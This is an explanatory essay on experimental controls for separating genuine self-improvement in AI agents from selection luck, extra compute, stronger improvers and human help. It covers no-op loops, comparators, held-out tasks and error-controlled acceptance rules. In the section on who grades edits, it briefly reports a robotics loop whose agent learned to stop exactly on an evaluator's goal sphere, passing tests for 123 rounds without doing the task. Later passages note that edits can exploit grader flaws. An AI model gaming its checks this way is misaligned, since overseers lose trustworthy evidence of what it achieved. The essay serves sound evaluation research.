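# Ablation designs that separate self-generated gains from external help in self-improving agents

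## What would it mean for an agent to have improved itself?

A self-improving agent is an AI system that changes some part of itself, keeps the changes that appear to help, and uses them in its later work. Most current examples are built around a large language model. The model alone only turns a prompt into text, so to repair a bug in a code base it needs ordinary software around it that provides instructions, tools, a memory, stored skills, and control code that decides what runs next. Engineers call this software the harness, or the scaffold. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (July 2026), represents an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and Σ is the harness. A self-improvement loop can retrain the weights, rewrite the harness, or do both. Rewriting the harness is usually faster and easier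 to undo, and it is also easier to experiment on because the model stays the same.

Research papers often support the claim that an agent improved itself by reporting a higher benchmark score after the self-improvement loop than before it. Both scores can be accurate and the claim still wrong, because it implies that the agent caused the gain. The gain may have come from luck in picking the best of many noisy results, extra computing, a stronger model that wrote the edits, or the people who designed the loop. An ablation removes or replaces one of these ingredients and measures the score again.

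### One round of the loop

Three roles recur in these systems. The solver is the agent that attempts the tasks, meaning a model together with its harness. The improver is the model and procedure that propose changes to the solver. The grader marks the attempts, and it may be a test suite, an answer key, another model or a person. Behind all of them stands a human designer. A typical round runs like this:

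1. **Attempt.** The solver works through the development tasks, the tasks whose scores the loop uses to choose edits. In the first round the solver is the seed agent, which a human usually wrote. A human usually picked the tasks too.
2. **Read.** The improver goes through the traces, the logs of what the solver did, often with the grader's marks beside them. The designer's code decides which traces it gets.
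3. **Propose.** The improver writes an edit to a prompt, a tool, a memory entry or the control code. The improver may be the solver itself, a second copy of the same model, or a stronger model.
4. **Score.** The edited solver attempts the development tasks and the grader marks the results.
5. **Keep or discard.** An acceptance rule compares the new score with the old one. The designer normally wrote the rule, and in some systems a person signs off on the change.

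After the last round the loop returns the evolved agent.

*Infinity Machine* (2026), a research agent, follows this outline closely. Its improver runs on Claude Opus 5.5, reads a bundle of recent runs, and proposes one bounded edit with a written prediction of what the edit will fix. Code that the improver may not alter then checks that the edit touches only permitted files, 12 at most, and grades the result on two sets of tasks. It accepts the edit only if neither score drops by more than 0.03 and the cost stays within 1.5 times that of the current version. A gain above 0.3 goes to a human for review. *Infinity Machine* calls one of the two task sets "held-out", but that set's scores help determine which edits are accepted. Measuring a gain requires a stricter definition, in which held-out tasks are those that nobody has used to choose an edit, a checkpoint or a setting. Under that definition,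 both sets are development tasks.

Other designs give the agent more of the work. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison built SICA, which has the best-scoring version of the agent so far edit the agent's own code after each round of benchmark tasks. Humans still defined the score, which gives half the weight to benchmark performance and a quarter each to dollar cost and running time. They also wrote the seed agent, which already had several sub-agents and an overseer that checks every 30 seconds for signs that a run is stuck.

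*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) gives a reason to look at who grades an agent's edits as well as who writes them. In its system, the improver proposed changes, and the evaluators, acceptance gates and memory selected among them. The paper argues that this selection determined what the loop learned. According to *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a census of studies that call their own systems recursively self-improving, accepted changes kept passing their tests for 123 rounds, but the robot never completed the target task. The evaluator used a sphere around the goal, and the agent learned to stop exactly on its surface. Humans repaired the harness about twice for every skill change the loop accepted.

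Self-improvement loops vary in how much a person intervenes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes loops in which a person reviews each change, loops in which an automatic signal does the grading and people audit the outcomes, and fully closed loops. In nearly all of the 1,250 papers it surveys, people still do the auditing.

### The gain as a contrast

In a hypothetical example, a team tests a coding agent on 200 development tasks. The seed agent solves 80 of them (40%). The improver then proposes 99 edits, and the evolved agent solves 110 (55%). The team announces that its agent has improved itself by 15 percentage points.

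The self-generated gain is a different quantity. It is the held-out score of the evolved agent minus the held-out score that the same model would have reached with the same resources but without the loop:

*G* = *H*(evolved agent) − *H*(same model, same resources, no loop)

The second term describes something that did not happen, so the experimenter has to build a stand-in for it. A budget-matched comparator is a baseline that omits the loop but uses the same amount of a stated resource, such as proposals, tokens or money. It might sample many answers to each task and keep the best, or run a larger search with the seed agent. A study should name the resource it matched because, as Chen and colleagues point out in their census, two methods that make equal numbers of proposals can still differ in tokens, training compute and elapsed time. The comparator also needs any outside help the evolved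 agent gets, such as web search. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) defines performance relative to both a deployment budget and the external support the experimenter has declared.

The 15 points in the example do not measure *G*. They are a sum:

rise on development tasks = overstatement + what the resources buy without the loop + *G*

The overstatement is the rise on the development tasks minus the rise on held-out tasks. The middle term is the comparator's held-out score minus the seed agent's. Suppose the seed agent also scores 40% on held-out tasks. If the evolved agent scores 54% there and the comparator 42%, the overstatement is 1 point, the resources alone added 2, and the loop added 12. If instead the evolved agent scores 48% and the comparator 50%, the overstatement is 7 points, the resources alone added 10, and *G* is −2, so the team would have done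 better to spend its money some other way. Both cases fit the announced 40% and 55%. Even in the second case the held-out score rose by 8 points, so held-out scores can't show whether the loop helped unless there is also a comparator.

Something close to the bad case has happened in practice. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, ran three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, and gave each method a budget of five rounds or five attempts. With unit tests available as feedback, the original harness averaged 67.6% and the evolved harness 69.7%, a before-and-after gain of 2.1 points. Five independent attempts with the original harness, keeping any that passed, reached 82.0%, which was 12.3 points higher than the evolved harness.

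That margin overstates the advantage of repeated sampling, which picked its answers using the same tests that determined the score. A deployed agent rarely has those tests. But when Wang and colleagues withheld them and let the model choose among its own answers, the order stayed the same, with repeated sampling at 72.3%, the original harness at 68.2%, and the evolved one at 67.4%. A fairer objection is that repeated sampling needs five attempts on every new task, whereas a good harness needs no further search once the team has it. Someone with thousands of tasks ahead might reasonably prefer the harness even if it scores slightly lower. The result also depends on the domain, and the same kind of comparison can favor a self-improvement loop. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games, evolving a harness for each task beat repeated refinement with a fixed harness by 80% at a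 matched budget.

SICA's headline result is a rise from 17% to 53% on a fixed subset of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The 53% is the peak of scores that varied widely between rounds: 47% in round 9, 27% in round 13, 53% in round 14 and 51% in round 15. Some of the dips may come from bad edits and some from noise, and one score per version isn't enough to tell them apart. The run cost about $7,000 in model calls, and the before-and-after comparison doesn't show what else that money could have bought.

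### Rival explanations and the controls that test them

Researchers in neighbouring areas have listed similar alternative explanations for an agent's gains. According to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), the SEAR benchmark separates the effect of retained experience from the effects of repeated attempts, task familiarity, privileged state (information about the environment that an agent wouldn't normally have), larger budgets and chance. When an agent edits its own harness, there are six possible explanations for a gain other than the self-improvement loop.

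| Rival explanation | How it could produce the invented 15 points | Control that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of lucky scores | The best of 100 noisy scores (the seed's and 99 others) looks better than it is | A no-op loop, which runs the full loop with edits that cannot change performance; a fresh score on held-out tasks |
| More search | Any 99 variants would have included a good one, whether or not the improver read the traces | Random edits, independently written harnesses, or placebo edits (same length and format, no useful content), with the same number of proposals |
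| More compute per task | The evolved agent makes longer or more numerous attempts | The seed agent with the same tokens or attempts per task |
| A stronger improver | A more capable model wrote the edits and passed on what it knew | One model in both roles |
| Human design | People supplied the decisive tool, hint or rule | A rerun of the loop without the human-supplied part; an expert-built harness at matched effort |
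| Benchmark shortcuts | The edits exploit quirks of the tasks or the grader | Tasks from another source and an independent grader; a knockout, which removes one discovered component and measures again |

The explanations can overlap, and an experiment that rules out one does not rule out the others. A held-out test set exposes lucky scores, but it can't show whether the gains came from a stronger improver, because that improver's good advice would also work on new tasks.

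Some of these effects are large. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, let small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scored better. With 16 tasks for choosing between versions, the final score on those tasks exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 tasks, the excess was 1 to 5 points. The invented team's 200 tasks are closer to the larger setting, but an excess of 5 points would still account for a third of the gain it announced.

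The "same model" in the definition of *G* also needs care, because an agent can contain more than one. Most of SICA ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5, but a reasoning sub-agent ran on OpenAI's o3-mini. When Robeyns and colleagues tested SICA on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, the main agent often just passed the problem to o3-mini. On its own, at high reasoning effort, o3-mini scored 87% and 79% on the two benchmarks, while the whole system averaged 76%. In such a system, an edit that only sends more work to the better model would count as self-improvement, so the comparator needs access to both models.

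Few studies run these controls. In the census by Chen and colleagues, 37% of 90 studies reported a comparator at a matched budget, and 19% reported a null control, such as shuffled feedback or random acceptance. An AI assistant proposed most of the classifications. In a smaller random sample that human readers checked, 28% of studies had null controls, so the true rate of null controls may be somewhat higher than 19%.

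None of the controls in the table shows whether the loop made the agent better at making improvements as well as at solving tasks. Testing this requires separate experiments.

### What "self" refers to

Even if every control favoured the loop, people would disagree about whether the agent had improved *itself*. Ren and colleagues define self-improvement broadly, as a "self-induced" update with two parts. The agent's own execution produces a learning signal, which may be traces, critiques, test outcomes or proposed edits, and an update rule turns that signal into a lasting change to the weights or the harness. The rule need not belong to the agent. For weight updates, they explicitly allow rule-based evaluators, learned reward models and auxiliary models, provided that the agent's own behaviour generates the data.

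Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, use a stricter standard based on who decides what to learn, how to learn it, and whether the learning is working. When human designers fix those decisions in advance, the process is "extrinsic", and by this standard the agent is not truly self-improving. One of their examples is STaR, a method in which a model attempts problems with known answers and then trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The model generates its own training data, so STaR fits the broad definition, but humans fixed the order of the tasks, the learning method and the test of success. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, comes closer to meeting their standard because it chooses its own next tasks and tracks its own skills, though it always acquires a skill by the same prescribed routine.

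Liu and van der Schaar's case against fixed procedures is partly practical. A routine that suits mathematics may fail on motor skills, and a routine that suits a weak agent may hold back a strong one. *Hyperagents* (2026) raises a related worry about fixed improvers and notes that adding another layer to improve the improver only moves the problem up a level. But it also reports that the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, can get better at self-improvement even though one step in its loop is handcrafted and never changes. This counts against the view that a single fixed human component disqualifies a system. Liu and van der Schaar call their evidence preliminary and ask for systematic studies.

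Other papers define self-improvement differently. Robeyns and colleagues say that ADAS, an earlier system for designing agents automatically, does not improve itself, because the agent that makes the improvements is separate from the agent that solves the tasks. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) requires that an AI-driven process propose the changes, which excludes random perturbation and human patches. The field uses the term more loosely than these definitions allow. Of the 90 studies in the census, 52 changed something belonging to the system that ran the loop, 25 changed a component that the system later used, and 13 improved a separate target.

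Much of this disagreement becomes testable once each definition names the part that must come from the agent, because an experimenter can then replace that part. To test whether the agent's own signal matters, the experimenter can give the improver another agent's traces, or none. To test whether the agent's own choice of what to learn matters, the experimenter can keep the loop but substitute a fixed schedule. In a test of this second kind, Voyager outperformed a curriculum designed by experts. The self-generated gain defined above is a more modest notion because it measures the effect of the whole loop, including the control code that humans wrote. A positive *G* therefore shows that the loop produced a gain, but not that the agent's own judgement contributed to it.

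### The human knowledge inside the model

A more radical objection is that none of the 15 points is self-generated. The model learned from human writing, including a lot of code and advice about how to organise work. If the improver adds the rule "run the tests before submitting", some engineer thought of it first. Liu and van der Schaar anticipate a version of this objection. They accept that humans bootstrapped every agent, but reply that what matters is whether the agent makes the decisions that shape its learning as it goes.

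Even if every rule an agent adds to its harness is human advice recalled from training, an ablation can still test whether feedback from its runs helped. The team can have the same model, with the same human knowledge in its weights, write harnesses at the same total cost without seeing any traces or scores. The team then picks the best of these on the same development tasks and compares it with the evolved agent on held-out tasks. If it does as well, feedback added nothing to what the model could already recall. If the evolved agent does better, the difference came from what it learned from the runs, perhaps that on these tasks the rule about running tests matters and twenty other sensible rules do not. Learning which human advice to apply is a real gain, even if none of the advice is new.

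Human help is easier to remove when it comes from outside the model's weights. Wang and colleagues, for example, switched off a component of their improver that could fetch benchmark-specific harnesses from external sources. Ren and colleagues repeat a criticism of a much older system, EURISKO, an early 1980s program that revised its own problem-solving rules. According to this criticism, EURISKO depended heavily on a user who interpreted its output and pruned unproductive rules by hand. Removing the user would have shown how much of the progress was the program's own.

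An ablation can only show what the score would have been with one component missing, so it cannot divide credit for a gain into percentages. If the 15-point gain disappears when either the model's knowledge or the feedback is removed, both were necessary, and the claim that the loop produced 40% of the gain has no clear meaning.

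## How much does the score rise when no edit helps?

A language-model agent's score varies between runs even when the agent hasn't changed, because the model picks its words partly at random and tools sometimes time out. The agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. A loop that keeps whichever version scores highest selects for lucky runs, so its best score rises even if no edit helps. The no-op loop measures how much it rises.

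### Building a no-op loop

A no-op loop keeps the real run's development tasks, number of proposals, attempts per task and acceptance rule, but replaces the edits with ones that don't change the agent's behavior. A script can generate these by renaming variables in the control code or rewording comments. A simpler option is to resubmit the unchanged seed agent each time as a new candidate. Any gain in this loop comes from selection.

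Renaming a function changes the prompt in some agent frameworks, because they copy function names and code comments into the tool descriptions that the model reads. Resubmitting the seed agent avoids this, but a loop that stores each version's score to save money will return that score instead of running the agent again, so the experimenter has to switch the storage off.

A single no-op run is not enough, because its result is noisy too. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of models that train on their own outputs, evaluates a frozen copy of the starting model the same way as the trained models and compares every statistic with the frozen copy's result. It warns against measuring this baseline only once, because one supposedly corrected threshold had a null value of 0.058 rather than 0.

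A substitute that takes less compute needs only repeated runs of the seed agent. The team runs it, say, 20 times on each development task and stores the outcomes. They then draw one stored outcome per task to make a simulated score, produce 100 such scores, keep the highest, and repeat the exercise thousands of times. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, did part of this for a method that evolves harnesses under limits on what the loop may propose and accept. Before each search they ran the unchanged seed harness repeatedly to measure how far apart two of its scores could land. The tolerance they derived was 1.7 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 2.0 points on a set of engineering design tasks, and 0.4 points on Harvey LAB, a set of legal tasks. Under their acceptance rule, a gain inside the tolerance does not count as evidence that justifies extra cost. A tolerance measured on pairs of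 scores can still be too narrow for judging the highest of several dozen scores.

### What luck alone produces

Chen and colleagues calculate the result of a no-op loop under simple assumptions. The loop scores the seed agent once, then scores *N* proposals and accepts each one that beats the current version's score. No proposal is better or worse than the seed, and the noise is independent across scores.

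All *N* + 1 scores are then draws from the same distribution, and the current version always holds the highest score so far. The first proposal has to beat one earlier score, which happens half the time. The second has to be the highest of three scores, which has a probability of 1/3, and the third the highest of four. Adding up these probabilities gives

expected number of accepted edits = 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/(*N* + 1)

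The sum is 2.9 for 25 proposals, 4.2 for 99, and 6.5 for 1,000. A loop with no useful edits would therefore log about four accepted edits out of 99, each scoring higher than the one before.

The loop ends with the highest of 100 scores. If the noise follows a bell curve, that score lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The seed's own score lies on average at the mean, so the expected false gain is 2.51 standard deviations. On held-out tasks, the expected gain is zero. The false gain depends on how many candidates the loop scores in total, regardless of the number of rounds, and it grows slowly. With 1,000 scores, it averages about 3.2 standard deviations.

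In the running example, the seed agent solves 40% of 200 development tasks. If every task is a coin toss that the agent wins 40% of the time, the standard deviation of its score is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 200) ≈ 0.035, or about 3.5 points

and the expected false gain is 2.51 times that, about 8.7 points. More than half of the announced 15 points could come from keeping the best of 100 scores. That figure is an average over many no-op runs, and roughly one run in 20 would reach 15 points or more. Most of those runs begin with an unlucky score for the seed agent, which makes everything after it look better. Scoring the seed several times before the loop starts removes most of that risk at little cost.

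### Why real loops depart from the formula

The coin-toss assumption makes the noise as large as it can be for a given average score. Real benchmarks usually contain many tasks that an agent always solves and many that it never solves, and neither kind adds noise. Suppose the seed agent always solves 60 of the 200 tasks, never solves 100, and solves each of the other 40 half the time. Its average is still 40%, but the standard deviation falls to about 1.6 points and the expected false gain falls to about 4 points.

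In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same web-browsing agent three times without any self-improvement. Its score had a standard deviation of about 2 points on 180 tasks from the GitLab section of WebArena, a benchmark built on working copies of websites. If each task were an independent coin toss with the agent's overall success rate of 55%, the standard deviation would have been 3.7 points. Three runs allow only a rough estimate, but with a standard deviation of 2 points, a loop that proposed 99 edits with no effect would still show a gain of about 5 points.

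Independence is a less safe assumption because each candidate in a real loop revises an earlier one, so the two often succeed and fail on the same tasks for the same reasons. Errors that all candidates share cancel out when the loop compares them. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, the expected false gain in the coin-toss example shrinks from 8.7 points to 6.1. Chen and colleagues note that perfectly correlated errors produce no accepted edits. Requiring a minimum margin for acceptance also changes how many edits are accepted. Errors shared only within a batch of runs can instead increase the false gain. If a slow server makes the seed agent fail some tasks on the first day, every later candidate looks better by comparison. Xia and colleagues guarded against this by scoring the seed and evolved harnesses in the same time window.

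An edit that doesn't help on average usually still changes which tasks the agent solves. A reworded instruction may gain ten tasks and lose ten others overall, yet produce a net gain on a particular set of development tasks, even if the agent always gives the same answer to a repeated question. A no-op loop, which resubmits an unchanged agent, captures the randomness between runs but not this luck in the choice of tasks, so it can understate how much selection raises the score. Placebo edits give a closer estimate, and they need a separate comparison.

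Hu and Tang's experiments show how large the combined effect can be when real edits have stopped helping. In one test, they started Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, from an instruction that an earlier run had already improved, and let it keep rewriting. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC) and bank customers' messages by intent (Banking77). With only 16 development items, the reported gains were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77. The results were similar for GEPA, a widely used program that improves prompts by reflecting on failures, when they started it from its own best result. With 16 items for choosing between prompts, the reported gain was 25 points on each task, while the true gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

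Hu and Tang also found that real edits can be harmful. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the version they would replace, depending on the setting. Selection makes harmful edits look good. Suppose an edit lowers the true score by 3 points, and the measured difference has a standard deviation of 3 points. The loop accepts the edit only if luck adds more than 3 points, and when that happens, luck adds about 4.6 on average. The log then shows a gain of about 1.6 points for an edit that lowered the true score by 3. If the loop draws new tasks every round and every proposal is harmful, the agent gets steadily worse while every accepted edit shows a gain. Most loops reuse their tasks, so the next candidate has to beat the current version's own lucky score. This limits the damage, but it may also cause the loop to reject real improvements.

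Selection luck isn't always this serious. In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four AI agents had 104 hours to train a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The agents were improving a separate model, not themselves, but they searched in the same way, requesting 255 full evaluations and building on whatever scored best. From the second day, they rescored their best candidates. Of 23 candidates, 19 had a first score above the average of their later ones, which would happen by chance about three times in a thousand. The average excess was only 0.4 points and the largest was 1.1, which is negligible compared with the campaign's rise in development score from 16.1 to 66.1. Luck matters more for small late steps, such as the one from 65.5 to 66.1 near the end, so rescoring the finalists was worthwhile. For the final model, *Athanor* reports the average of several evaluations instead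 of the best one.

### Held-out tasks

Rescoring on held-out tasks can take few extra evaluations. Hu and Tang scored the first and last versions of an instruction on 64 held-out items, which took a tenth as many evaluations as the loop. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many of the gains that papers report, and Hu and Tang estimate that detecting a gain of a few points would take several hundred items.

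The same limit applies to the invented team. With 200 held-out tasks, and each agent's result on each task as noisy as a coin toss, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the agents is about 10 points. The team could distinguish a true gain of 15 points from noise, but not a gain of 5. The margin is smaller if the agents get the same result on most tasks, because only tasks where their results differ add noise to the comparison.

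Tasks hidden from the improver are not held out if their scores decide which edits are accepted. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), in which a language model writes programs that alter its own weights, keeps a set of 500 problems that the model never reads, which prevents it from memorising the answers. In each generation, eight sessions each produce one candidate, and the system accepts the candidate with the largest positive gain on those problems, so they serve as a development set. If no edit in the first generation helped and the noise were independent, at least one candidate would still outscore the current model by chance eight times out of nine, because the current model would be kept only if its score were the highest of the nine.

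Testing on held-out tasks from the same benchmark can also fail to show that a gain is specific to that benchmark. Xia and colleagues evolved harnesses on 120 Harvey LAB tasks, then tested them on 40 other Harvey LAB tasks and on three different benchmarks of office and professional work. The table compares RRSI with the same search without any of its restraints.

| Harness | Development tasks | Held-out tasks, same benchmark | Average of three other benchmarks |
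|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Evolved without restraints | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
| Evolved with RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

The unrestrained search gained 3.4 points on its development tasks, well above the 0.4-point tolerance, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the gain. The gain fell to 2.0 points on held-out tasks from the same benchmark and 0.6 on the other benchmarks. RRSI gained least on the development tasks and most elsewhere. Choosing by development scores alone would therefore have meant picking the wrong harness, and adding the 40 held-out tasks would have shown almost no difference between the two. Much of what the unrestrained search learned was apparently specific to Harvey LAB, but identifying it requires looking inside the evolved harness. The comparison doesn't cleanly measure overfitting, because the unrestrained harness also used more tokens per attempt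 (3.80 million, versus 2.42 million for RRSI).

A different benchmark isn't automatically a fair test either, since it may be harder. In Athanor, the trained model scored 66.1 on the development tasks and 46.7 on a held-out suite that the agents did not know existed. The official instruction-following version of the same small model, which nobody had tuned in this campaign, fell by nearly as much, from 66.4 to 48.0, so most of the drop comes from harder tasks rather than overfitting. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues compared gains on the held-out suite itself, where the trained model's gain over the untrained model was 97% of the official version's gain.

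New tasks don't remove grading errors if the same grader scores both the development and held-out tasks, because its bias carries over. Chen and colleagues use a coefficient λ for the share of the development grader's bias that the held-out grader also has. The error in the held-out gain is λ times the change in that bias. For example, if the development grader gives higher scores to longer answers, the loop may gain 6 points by making answers longer. If the held-out grader's bias toward length is half as strong, λ is 0.5 and the held-out gain is 3 points too high. Graders from different companies may still share a bias, so using another company's model does not guarantee that λ is zero. Where the task allows it, a program that checks the result or a fixed set of answers labelled by people gives a better reference point.

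### Rerunning the whole loop

Scoring one evolved agent on held-out tasks shows whether it is better than its seed. Testing whether the loop would produce a similar agent again requires repeating the whole search from the same seed agent and scoring each result on held-out tasks. Scoring one evolved agent five times takes much less compute, but it only measures the noise in that agent's score.

The difference between runs can be large. In *Self-WSP* (2026), another system in which a language model edits its own weights, 11 of 24 runs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, gained more than 23 points, and the other 13 gained less than 10. A few lucky proposals produced most of the large gains. These gains differ from lucky scores because the improved models may really be better, but the search found a good edit in some runs and not in others. A paper that reported only one run could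 have described the method as a great success or a modest one.

Agents that learn from memory have a similar problem. They write notes after each task and consult them later, so a chance event early in a run can affect all later tasks. Ye and colleagues tested Agent Workflow Memory, which stores reusable procedures from successful attempts, and ReasoningBank, which stores lessons from successes and failures. They ran each method three times under identical conditions on three web-browsing benchmarks, using GPT-5-mini. The agents learned from the true outcome of each task instead of another model's guess. Scores varied more between runs with memory than without it in 17 of 24 comparisons. On the 180 GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst run was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Averaged over three runs of WebArena, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points, which was not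 statistically significant (p = 0.23).

Ye and colleagues also tested the effect of task order. Benchmark authors tend to write easy tasks first, and on WebArena the agent without memory solved about 75% of the earliest tasks but under 40% of those after roughly the 150th. An agent that learns as it goes therefore starts with easy successes before it reaches harder tasks. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the order, ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points became a loss of 4.5. Repeated runs in the default order would not have revealed this, because they would all have had the same helpful sequence. Full-loop reruns should vary the conditions that a real user would vary, which for these agents include task order. They tested only two shuffled sequences, so the size of the loss is uncertain, and ReasoningBank was less sensitive to order on VisualWebArena, where tasks also involve images.

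RRSI is a more reassuring example. Xia and colleagues first ran a paired bootstrap, which recalculated the difference between the evolved and seed harnesses on 10,000 random samples of the benchmark's tasks, drawn with repeats allowed. On SWE-bench Verified, which wasn't used in the search, the gain was 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 4.0. The bootstrap takes both harnesses as given, so it can't show what another search would have found. To check that, they repeated every search once. The average on the three other benchmarks was 43.6 after the first search and 43.7 after the second. The largest difference between first and second searches was 1.8 points, on Terminal-Bench's development tasks.

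Two runs that agree are encouraging but weak evidence that the loop is stable. Two runs picked at random from the 24 in *Self-WSP* would fall into the same group almost half the time, giving a false impression of consistency. More runs are expensive. Five repetitions would cost about $35,000 at SICA's price of about $7,000 per run, and Zhou and colleagues put their single campaign at about $11,800. Publishing only the best repetition would reintroduce selection bias, this time from choosing among whole runs.

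Reruns also need held-out scores, because the false gain from selection is highly repeatable. In the no-op loop with 99 proposals, the seed agent has the highest of the 100 scores in only 1 run out of 100, so the other 99 runs show an improvement on the development tasks. A team that ran such a loop five times and saw a gain of about 9 points each time might conclude that it had found a reliable method.

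### Acceptance rules with an error guarantee

Instead of correcting the score afterwards, a team can use a stricter rule that accepts fewer useless edits, but stricter rules also reject real improvements. Hu and Tang compared several rules with simply accepting any higher score. One rule accepted an edit only if a standard statistical test found it better at the 5% level. On TREC, that rule ended 7.4 points behind simple acceptance for the smaller model and 12.3 points behind for the larger one. Another rule chose the best candidate on half of the tasks and confirmed it on the other half. It also did no better than simple acceptance over whole runs.

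Standard tests also assume that nobody looked at the test tasks while producing the candidate. A loop breaks this assumption after one round, because the improver has seen how the last candidate scored and adapts its next proposal to that result. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with REUSE, a procedure that allows a team to use one fixed set of evaluation tasks in every round. The team chooses an error rate α, for example 5%. With probability of at least 1 − α, every edit that REUSE accepts during the whole run is a true improvement on the kind of task the set was drawn from.

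REUSE achieves this by telling the improver only which candidate, if any, the procedure accepted on the evaluation set. The improver may study other development tasks freely. All its information about the evaluation tasks is therefore in the list of past decisions, and the number of possible lists is finite. For any given list, the evaluation tasks cannot otherwise influence the next candidate, so an ordinary test is valid. REUSE divides the permitted error among all the lists that could have occurred.

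If there have been *p* acceptances before round *t*, and each round has *K* candidates, there are C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^*p* possible lists, where C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose the *p* successful rounds. Each comparison receives an error allowance of

δ = α / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^(*p* + 1)]

The test uses only tasks that one version solves and the other fails. It calculates the probability that fair coin flips would give the candidate at least as many wins. REUSE accepts a candidate if that probability is below a set fraction of δ, and uses the rest of δ to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the total improvement so far.

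In the running example, suppose there is one candidate per round, α = 5%, half of δ is used for the test, and the candidate and the current version differ on 40 of the 200 tasks. In the first round, the candidate has to win at least 29 of the 40, a net gain of 9 points. By round 99, after four acceptances, there are about 3.6 million possible lists of decisions, so even a candidate that won all 40 would fail. With only 200 tasks, the guarantee would effectively stop the loop from accepting edits.

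Sun and colleagues tested REUSE where data were plentiful. A language model proposed changes to a program that classifies forest cover from map data, with eight candidates in each of 200 rounds and evaluation sets of 2,000 or 10,000 examples. They ran each experiment 30 times and used 50,000 separate examples to check whether each accepted change had helped. With 2,000 evaluation examples, accepting the best-scoring candidate in each round led to 13 acceptances per run. Across the 30 runs, 75 acceptances were false, almost a fifth of the total. REUSE accepted about 3 changes per run, and none was false. A simpler correction that divides the error rate equally among all 1,600 comparisons also avoided false acceptances, but it improved the classifier by only 2.35 points, compared with 7.02 for REUSE.

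The uncorrected loop improved the classifier by 7.04 points. Its 75 false acceptances did no lasting harm, probably because later real improvements outweighed them. REUSE did not produce a better classifier, but it gave a more trustworthy record of which changes worked, and its development score overstated the final gain by only 0.05 points, compared with 0.43 for the uncorrected loop. That record is useful to a team choosing which edits to carry over to another agent, but much less so to one that only wants the best final version.

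The method is harder to apply to agent benchmarks. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, and each attempt can take many minutes and millions of tokens, so an evaluation set of 2,000 tasks is impractical for most teams. The evaluation tasks also must not have been used to build the seed agent, which rules out a public benchmark that its designers tuned it against. The guarantee covers only the score as the grader defines it, so an edit that exploits flaws in the grader on most tasks is a true improvement by REUSE's definition, and REUSE would accept it.

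## Do informed edits beat random, empty or independent ones at the same search budget?

An evolved agent that beats its seed on held-out tasks is a better agent, but the improver may not have needed feedback to produce it. A team can test this by repeating the search with the same search budget while withholding some of the improver's information, then comparing the two resulting agents on held-out tasks.

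### What each baseline takes away

Each baseline in the table omits one part of an informed search. Baselines that keep more useful information are harder to beat.

| Baseline | What it takes away | What a win over it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random code changes | The language model | The model can write edits that run |
| Random choice from a list of plausible edits | Any reason to prefer one edit to another | Fitting the edits to this agent and these tasks helps |
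| Edits written without traces or scores | All evidence from the agent's runs | Something in the runs helps |
| Edits written from shuffled traces | The link between an attempt and its result | Accurate feedback helps, beyond familiarity with the tasks |
| Random acceptance | The use of scores to decide what to keep | Selection helps |
| Placebo edits | The useful content of an edit | The content helps, beyond its length and format |
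| Independent sampling | Memory of earlier edits | Building on earlier edits helps |

Random code changes are a weak baseline. A script that deletes lines or swaps operators breaks most programs, so nearly all of its 99 candidates would score zero. Beating it shows only that a language model can write working code. For a fairer test, the team asks the model for several hundred changes that often help coding agents, such as a retry after a failed command or a longer time limit, and picks 99 at random. Most of them will run, and a few may help.

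Edits written without traces are harder to beat, because the improver still reads the seed agent's code and a description of the tasks. If informed edits do better, something in the traces helped, but traces show both what the tasks look like and which attempts failed and why. To separate these two kinds of information, the team in the running example keeps all 200 traces but randomly reassigns their 80 pass marks and 120 fail marks, so the improver may read a successful repair labelled as a failure. The team also has to remove test output from the traces, since it would reveal the true results. If edits from real and shuffled traces work equally well, and both beat edits written without traces, then the improver gained from seeing the tasks and not from the marks. If shuffled traces do worse than none, the false marks misled the improver, and comparing real traces with shuffled ones exaggerates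 the value of correct marks.

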